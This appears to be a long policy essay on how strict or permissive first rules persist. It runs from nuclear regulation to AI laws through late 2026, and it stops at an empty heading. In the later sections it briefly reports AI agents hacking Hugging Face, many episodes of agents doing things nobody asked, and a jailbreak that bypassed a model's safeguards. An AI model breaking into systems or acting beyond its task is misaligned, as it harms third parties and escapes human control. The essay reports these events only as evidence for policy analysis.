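A permissive rule gives an industry time to become powerful. Rajan argues in *The tradeoffs of AI regulation* that American regulators typically wait until an industry is large enough to matter, and by then it can shape the rules meant to restrain it. His example is the cryptocurrency industry, whose political groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 American elections.

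Rajan, an economist who used to run India's central bank, thinks early regulation has the opposite problem. When European regulators step in, the new companies are still too small to have much influence, and the established companies they threaten dominate the debate. Banks, for example, have good reason to want strict rules for cryptocurrency. Rajan concludes that America regulates too little and too late, while Europe regulates too much too soon.

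A large industry doesn't always resist tighter rules. The makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell, but derivatives dealers did not. Powerful companies decide whether to resist a new rule based on whether they expect to make money under it, and their size only determines how well they can fight it.

A strict rule can keep out competitors, which gives existing companies a reason to defend it. New York limited the number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2013 a licence cost over a million dollars. Drivers who had borrowed to buy one earned no extra profit from the limit, because the price already reflected it, but removing the limit would have ruined them. Industry pressure can therefore hinder either loosening or tightening, depending on which companies the first rule has helped.

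Defenders of an existing rule sometimes lose. For 40 years, American regulators let no new major airline into the market. Most of the big airlines opposed change, but Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. It helped that some airlines flew only within California or Texas and so were exempt from the federal rules. Some of their fares were about half those on similar federally regulated routes. Passengers elsewhere could see that fares might be lower without the rules, a comparison that people under a strict rule usually can't make.

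### Exempting what already exists

Legislators often exempt existing products to get a stricter rule passed, as the United States did with some 60,000 chemicals. Congress similarly exempted existing power plants when it ordered national emission standards for new ones in 1970. This gave owners a reason to keep dirty old plants running instead of building cleaner ones.

Grandfathering makes a tighter rule easier to pass but less effective. It can also make the rule harder to loosen later, because the exempt companies benefit when newcomers have to meet a costly standard. There is still a good case for grandfathering when existing projects would be very expensive to change. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends letting builders finish half-built reactors under the old rules.

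### Rules that stand still

A rule can become wrong without anyone changing it. Political scientists call this "policy drift". People who like the effects of an outdated rule can keep it just by blocking new legislation, which is usually much easier than passing it.

Drift can make a rule too lax. In 1986 Congress let the police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, on the assumption that anyone who left a message on a server that long had abandoned it. Storage then became so cheap that people kept their old emails. An appeals court required a warrant in 2010, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to add that requirement to the statute, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

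A rule can also become too strict. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so engineers who designed a quieter supersonic plane still couldn't sell it for those routes. In June 2025, 52 years later, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. Drift hinders loosening and tightening equally, and it affects fast-moving technologies most.

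### How nuclear rules accumulated

American rules on nuclear power show how regulation can become very strict one reasonable step at a time. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how the commission, the electric utilities and a congressional committee formed an alliance, and how new campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke it up in the 1970s.

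The commission's early decisions also helped determine which technology survived. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, report that researchers were studying dozens of reactor types in the 1950s, but that by 1962 the commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety. The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines probably contributed to this too.

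The number of official guides on how to design and build reactors rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators had good reasons for some of the new requirements. IFP notes that designers had ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Regulators could justify another rule after each discovery without anyone having to justify the rules as a whole.

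Regulators often applied new rules to reactors already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and redesign whatever was connected to it. A 1980 study found that construction workers lost almost six hours a week to redoing work, and more to waiting for tools, materials and other crews. French managers instead saved new ideas for the next series of reactors.

### What did regulation add to the cost?

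Nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost at most $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to IFP, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Researchers have measured regulation's share of the increase in very different ways. The table includes estimates from *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an essay by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank.

| Source | Comparison | Estimate |
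|---|---|---|
| 1980 study cited by IFP | Late 1960s to mid-1970s | Regulation raised plant costs by 176% |
| Breakthrough Institute | Before and after new rules that followed a 1971 court decision on environmental reviews | Costs rose by about 25% |
| Breakthrough Institute | Reactors finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and those under construction at the time | Median cost was 2.8 times as high |

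The before-and-after comparisons include the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs also raised costs, but argues that the two sharp jumps fit the timing of the new rules too well for regulation to be a minor cause.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) instead broke costs into their components. For one common reactor type, indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The government database used in the study lists new safety rules among the reasons, along with poor planning and low morale.

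Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 per cent of that increase came from safety inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. Writers often misuse this figure. IFP, for example, takes it to mean that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the increase in the cost of whole plants from 1976 to 1988, but the containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total. The figure may also understate regulation's effect on the building itself, because the researchers put some of the work that regulators required, such as extra documentation, in another category.

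Regulation was clearly a major cause of the increase, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share. It is also unclear how much of the spending was worthwhile. The Breakthrough Institute points out that the Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on public health, even though the plant lacked the safety systems that regulators demanded afterwards. This is some evidence that the older plants were already fairly safe, but a single accident can't show how often a worse one would have happened.

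### Attempts to loosen nuclear rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, can amend its own rules, as the NIH could with recombinant DNA. It still found it hard to loosen them. In 1990 it proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose people to very little radiation. Five states responded by banning such waste from their landfills, dozens of environmental groups sued, and the NRC suspended the policy.

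Another reform made construction harder. The NRC used to license construction and operation separately, so builders could start without a complete design and then face new demands. In the 1990s it introduced a single licence for a complete design. IFP reports that builders then needed several layers of approval to depart from that design, even when parts turned out not to fit.

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went much further. It called for a complete revision of the rules within 18 months and a decision on each new reactor application within 18 months. It also required the NRC to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

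*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the NRC had proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing by early July 2026. The agency did not complete its first major change to the reactor rules under the order until 22 October, after 17 of the 18 months. This change lets companies support their applications with results from government demonstration reactors, but they must still meet all NRC safety requirements, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). Eight days later, the agency finalised a faster process for contested hearings, which should settle most cases in about a year (Newsroom America). In November it narrowed the role of its independent safety committee to novel and safety-significant questions.

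The rest missed the 23 November deadline. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had already said in September that the overhaul would run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring White House approval for rule changes. Nieh denies this. If the think tank is right, the pressure that finally got the rules loosened could also make it harder to tighten them after a warning.

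As requirements accumulate, they mainly make loosening harder. Regulators can add a requirement after each accident, but to remove one they must show that the plant would be safe without it, and designers have often built other systems around it. The NRC has had the support of Congress and the president and has not needed a new statute, yet it has taken longer to make its first major change than the NIH took to move its first revision from published draft into force.

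### Is loosening harder than tightening?

Tightening took longer than loosening in most of the historical cases, but the comparison is unfair. The time to tighten is measured from the first credible warning, when the evidence may still be weak, whereas the time to loosen Europe's crop rules is measured from an official study that had already found them unfit.

How easily a rule changes seems to depend more on whether there has been a visible disaster than on whether the change tightens or loosens the rule. Tightening can be quick after a disaster, as it was after thalidomide and Three Mile Island. It is probably hardest beforehand, when the industry already exists but no one has been harmed yet. Loosening rarely gets a comparable push, since no single event reveals the harm done by a needless restriction. So t may be higher than r if a danger gives small, visible warnings, but if the first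 clear sign is a catastrophe, t could be very low before it, when tightening would matter most.

The best systematic evidence shows only that first decisions last. Among more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums since 1900, those that narrowly passed were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later than those that narrowly failed. This is strong evidence of lock-in, because chance largely decides the outcome of a very close vote. Policies that attracted less public interest persisted more. But the evidence doesn't establish whether strict rules outlast permissive ones, and most rules on new technology come from agencies and legislatures, not referendums. Estimates of r and t for a new technology still rest mostly on a few well-known cases and a judgment about who will oppose changes.

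## What AI laws have done since 2023

AI laws are too new to show how long a first rule lasts, but governments have already changed several of them. The European Union, Colorado and China began with fairly strict rules and then softened them. California, New York and the US government added rules where they had few or none, and softened some of those too.

### The European Union postpones its strictest duties

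The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, leaves most uses of AI alone. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Its longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or acts as a safety component in a medical device. Before selling such a system, a company must manage the system's risks, check its training data and make sure people can oversee it. The default for these systems is strict but well short of a ban, since companies usually certify their own compliance.

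The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that have their own safety laws. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its changes were the first formal amendments to the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

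Legislators explained the delay in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. Legislators also wrote that they did not want to reduce the level of protection. But postponing the duties by 12 to 16 months also postpones any protection they provide.

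The standards were late, but there was also political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed the delay that November, presenting it as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden of regulation. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report in The Regulatory Review that the Trump administration had also pressed the EU to loosen its rules, especially for very large American companies.

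None of the official reasons was that high-risk AI had turned out to be safer than expected. The preamble mentions experience with the parts of the act that already applied, but nobody had to comply with the high-risk duties yet. Legislators knew that companies were struggling to prepare, but they did not know what compliance would cost or how much harm the duties would prevent.

The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the same problem will return if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

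The delay also widens the act's exemption for existing systems. A high-risk system can stay on sale without meeting the new duties if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before those duties apply and its design does not change significantly. Companies now have up to 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption. The exemption also gives them a reason not to redesign those systems, even when doing so would make them safer.

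Other changes were smaller. Companies now have to support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff, rather than ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of it. All small and medium-sized businesses can use a simplified quality-management system previously open only to the smallest. The definition of a safety component no longer covers AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements by August 2028.

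The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, whereas the EU's exemption for gene-edited crops will apply five years after the Commission proposed it. A deadline probably explains much of the difference, because new AI duties would have started within days if legislators had failed to agree. Without an agreement on crops, the old rules would have continued.

### A new ban in the same law

The Omnibus also tightened the act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second ban targets "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

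The bans cover tools built for this purpose. They also cover general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A company can still develop a model that is technically able to produce nudity. Cartoons remain legal, as do images made with the consent of the person shown.

The Commission's proposal did not contain these bans. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations after, around the new year, users of the social network X had been getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The bans began to apply about 11 months after the scandal, while Britain took seven years to regulate social media after the warnings of 2017 and 2018. It helped that the harm was plain, the victims were identifiable, hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps in public, and a bill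 amending the AI Act was already before Parliament.

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. The office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. So the law relaxed duties on ordinary high-risk systems while strengthening supervision of the biggest AI companies.

### Colorado repeals its act before it applies

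Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that resembled the high-risk part of the EU's act. It covered AI used for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and those businesses also had to assess each system's impact every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes during their regular session in 2025 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In a special session that year, they agreed only to delay the law until the end of June 2026. A working group of lawmakers and officials then tried to break the deadlock.

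Meanwhile the developer xAI had challenged the law in federal court. A judge halted its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined xAI's side, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 act never took effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

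The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It mainly keeps disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also gives consumers certain rights when an automated tool materially influences a decision about them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

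Colorado's legislators were partly responding to events elsewhere. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's decision that month to delay its own act. A government that loosens its rules can encourage others to do the same, even if none has learned anything new about the danger.

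### China softens its draft in three months

China issued its first rules for generative AI on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules on "deep synthesis" required companies to label realistic synthetic content. They stayed in force after ChatGPT's release, and the next set of rules relied on them for labelling. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, therefore overstates their failure in calling them a striking case of rules becoming obsolete. Neuillé argues that they were inadequate for technology that the public had suddenly begun using on a large scale, and that even their terminology was out of date.

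In April 2023 the agency published draft rules specifically for generative AI. It issued the final rules in July, and they took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Explicitly excludes research and services not offered to the public in China |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
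| Training data | Companies must guarantee its accuracy | Companies must take effective measures to improve it |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Remove it and correct the model, with no set deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such requirement |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | Penalties under other laws |

The draft's accuracy requirement was nearly impossible to meet, since no developer could guarantee that a chatbot would never produce a false statement. Companies and scholars said so during the public comment period. The government also worried about falling behind the United States. Six other bodies signed the final version, including the economic planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, which had more reason to care about growth than a censor did.

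The final rules were still strict by Western standards. A company had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion. In practice this worked as a licence, but the government quickly began granting permission. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, about two weeks after the rules took effect, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 services had registered. China therefore loosened its rules first by softening the text and then by approving services generously.

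The permits mainly controlled political content, so they are little evidence of how China would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon. A general AI law has been under discussion since at least 2023, when the government put one on its legislative plan. On 3 November 2026 the planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency was promising tighter rules, but no text had followed by early December.

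### California and New York settle on disclosure

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American bill aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

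Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after heavy lobbying on both sides. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be as dangerous. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the bill's threshold, which measured the computing power used in training, would have become a poor way to identify the leading models within a year, because developers soon began to get better results by giving models more computing power while they answered questions. Leicht finds the same problem in the AI Act. Its drafters first aimed at particular uses of AI, then added general-purpose models at the last minute, and by then the technology was changing again.

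Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency and reported that the evidence of serious risks, including AI's help with making biological and chemical weapons, had grown since the veto. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

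New York went through a similar process in less time. The legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. She complained in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

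The amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. As in California, the main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine for one of them would be less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The amendments also removed the original bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

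New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to write further rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Washington tries to stop the states

The US government was the first to move towards fewer rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their training activities and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have required regular reports.

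Congress then considered a moratorium on state AI laws, originally meant to last ten years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Leicht thinks the fight was much closer than it looks from the vote.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again, this time by executive order. He told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway a few days later. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it. The order can still influence legislators who want to avoid a lawsuit, as it seems to have done in Colorado.

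Several proposals would replace the state laws with a federal one. The White House published a policy framework in 2026 that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the policy database AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

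Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these drafts had become law by early December 2026.

If Congress overrode state AI laws without first passing a federal rule, it would repeat part of what it did with derivatives in 2000, when it overrode state laws and left federal regulators with little power.

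### Mythos, hacking incidents and the White House Accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software first. On 9 June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had followed its own strict-first policy, which no law required, and relaxed it after two months without needing anyone's approval.

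Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts. The order's timing and its resemblance to Project Glasswing suggest that Mythos helped prompt it.

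The administration kept the details of this arrangement secret. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Secrecy can be sensible when a model has found security flaws that nobody has fixed, but if the rules of the review are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days is enough or whether companies are cooperating.

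By then several AI systems had broken into computers. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says that the hack set off the latest push for safety, and relays a New York Times report that months earlier OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models. The hack also led to a class action under a Californian law against computer crime, which shows that general law can apply where there is no special rule for AI.

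On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and form a committee of board members to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord leaves open whether the steps should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" but did not announce a way to enforce it.

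The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

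The companies have no date by which their auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor checked no models for months.

### How quickly the rules changed, and why

The table counts the months between the first position and the official decision that changed it.

| Jurisdiction | First position | Change | Months | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
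| EU, high-risk AI | AI Act, June 2024 | Loosened: duties postponed, July 2026 | 25 | Late standards, lobbying, reported American pressure |
| EU, intimate images | No specific ban in the AI Act, June 2024 | Tightened: ban, July 2026 | 25 | Incidents |
| Colorado | AI act, May 2024 | Loosened: repealed and replaced, May 2026 | 24 | Lobbying, federal pressure, a lawsuit |
| China | Draft rules, April 2023 | Loosened: final rules, July 2023 | 3 | Comments from companies, wish to compete |
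| US government | Reporting order, October 2023 | Loosened: revoked, January 2025 | 15 | New president |
| US government | No such order, January 2025 | Tightened: voluntary accord, September 2026 | 20 | Incidents |
| California | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Tightened: SB 53, September 2025 | 12 | Expert report, milder bill |
| New York | RAISE Act, December 2025 | Loosened: amended, March 2026 | 3 | Governor's objections, wish to match California |

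Every change came within about two years, much faster than in most of the older cases. But the governments were mostly changing rules that were not yet in force. The EU postponed the high-risk duties before they applied, Colorado and New York amended acts that had not taken effect, and China softened a draft. Biden's order is a partial exception, because some of its duties had been in force for about a year.

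In the two-period example, regulators relax a strict rule after they learn that a technology is safe. Here they relaxed the rules without that information and gave up a chance to collect it. Colorado's yearly assessments, for instance, would have produced records of how automated decisions affected people. The next legislature to consider requiring such assessments will not have those records.

Legislators can sometimes see that a rule is badly written before it is enforced. China's demand for perfectly accurate output was obviously unworkable, and duties for high-risk AI systems are hard to obey without the standards that explain them, so changing these rules early was reasonable. Colorado's removal of the duty of care is harder to defend on those grounds, since the legislature could have clarified the duty and tried it for a year.

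The record also weakens the claim that strict AI rules are bound to last, at least in their first two years, but it provides much less evidence about later years. Before a rule applies, companies have spent little on compliance and no one has built a business that depends on it, so the rule does not yet have most of the defenders that established rules usually have.

Tightening has been quick too, but most of it consists of disclosure and voluntary promises. California and New York require large developers by law to publish safety plans and follow them, but the developers write the plans themselves. The June order and the White House Accord depend entirely on cooperation. None of these American measures lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model.

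The main exceptions are European. The EU bans nudification apps outright, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Omnibus delayed the rules on hiring software but not these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them or force them to withdraw a model from the European market.

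The American incidents of 2026 led to a response within months, but it was voluntary. Some of the companies' leaders think voluntary measures are not enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding federal rules in November, while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

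## Which order suits catastrophic AI risk

Companies signed the White House Accord voluntarily, but three months earlier the American government had forced one of them, Anthropic, to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

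Those weeks are useful evidence in an older dispute about when governments should restrict frontier AI. One side wants restrictions before anyone has proved it dangerous, while the other expects governments to have time to act after evidence of danger emerges.

### The case for a strict start

The argument for starting strict has four premises:

1. Some of the harms that AI could do, such as mass deaths or a loss of control, are permanent.
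2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company publishes them.
3. AI may change faster than legislators can respond.
4. There may be no clear warning before a catastrophe.

If all four are true, regulators can't correct a permissive rule in time. In the two-period example, t would be close to zero for the harms that matter most.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance takes the strictest position. It recommends that countries first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then probably use it for a long halt. MIRI would start now because building the switch could take years. Governments could agree to build it even if they disagree about whether to halt.

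Critics seldom dispute the first two premises, but some deny that a danger nobody has demonstrated can justify a law. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil* argues that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. But Tokson accepts that regulation would be wrong if policymakers judged that the uncertain benefits it blocked outweighed the uncertain harms.

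The third premise has support from Leicht, who opposes comprehensive regulation for now but points out that effects on jobs, growth or accidents show up only after a technology has spread. A model could stay just short of some transformative ability for months and then gain it through a small improvement.

### Ball's three conditions

The best reply to the strict-first argument comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who later drafted much of President Trump's AI Action Plan. Ball (2024), in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, opposed California's SB 1047 as premature. He argued that waiting would fail only if three things all happened:

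1. Models leap from doing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at around $500 million in damage.
2. Those models are uncontrolled. They might start out open, their closed developers might control them badly, open developers might soon publish equally dangerous ones, or a malicious group might build its own.
3. Policymakers stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

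Ball found the first condition the most believable. He doubted the second because training a frontier model costs billions, and a company with that much money would have to be fanatical to publish a weapon. Developers of closed models can also watch their users, and "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) leaves a pattern they can detect. On the third, he pointed to how quickly governments took control of daily life during the COVID-19 pandemic.

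Ball deserves credit for naming testable conditions, but his argument has two weaknesses that were visible in 2024. First, the conditions are related, since a sudden leap would also make it harder for developers to keep control and for governments to react in time. Second, even an unlikely combination can justify a strict start. If the three conditions were independent and had chances of 50, 50 and 20 per cent, they would all hold 5 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of the two-period example, a 5 per cent chance would favour a strict rule when the harm is more than 20 times the benefit.

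### What happened to each condition in 2026

A leap of sorts had taken place by spring, when, according to Mondaq, models including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. In a June interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said he had expected "scary cyber capabilities" in late 2025 or early 2026. The condition came only partly true, because none of the year's known agent incidents did damage on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to address.

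The second condition came closer to being met than Ball expected. The hacking models did start out closed. But within days of Fable's release, officials learned of a jailbreak that got around some of its safeguards, though its severity remains unclear. AI agents were a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. Ball argued in 2024 for trusting closed developers because they would notice malicious customers, but that helps little when a company's own agent misbehaves without one.

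Open developers also followed. Ball had predicted that the Chinese company DeepSeek would stop publishing its best model by the end of March 2026, but DeepSeek didn't stop. He still expects open models to lag behind closed ones, but a lag of some months only delays the problem. Rivals can shorten the lag by "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

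The third condition clearly failed, as Ball had said it would. The government acted well within his 6 to 18 months.

| 2026 | Official response |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview; some people close to the administration play down the danger |
| 21 May | Trump is due to sign an order on testing but postpones it |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker order with voluntary tests |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
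| 26 June | The government lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |

*Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Trump postponed the order after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The final version stated that it created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the government took a model off the market.

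Ball had hoped that waiting would produce rules based on evidence and aimed at the real risks, but the response was fast and improvised. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Commerce Department acted before the order's testing process could have started. The government's AI testing centre, which Ball had counted on in 2024 to examine new models, was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames years without proper regulation, which left officials with no thresholds for deciding when to block a model.

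Waiting can therefore fail even when governments are alarmed. Ball's third condition should have been that governments can't act effectively in time, which is more easily met than the condition that they are indifferent. The June order worked because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come three days too late.

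The year's evidence on whether a clear warning will come was also mixed. There were many warnings about hacking and disobedient agents. Ball concluded that the United States now takes catastrophic AI risk seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of halting AI, replied that this was true only of catastrophes "that have survivors". Mowshowitz largely agrees with Yudkowsky that officials have taken up a few narrow worries but not the general problem of AI that outsmarts people. A government that reacts well to hacking may still miss a danger that arrives without smaller warnings first.

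### How Ball changed his mind

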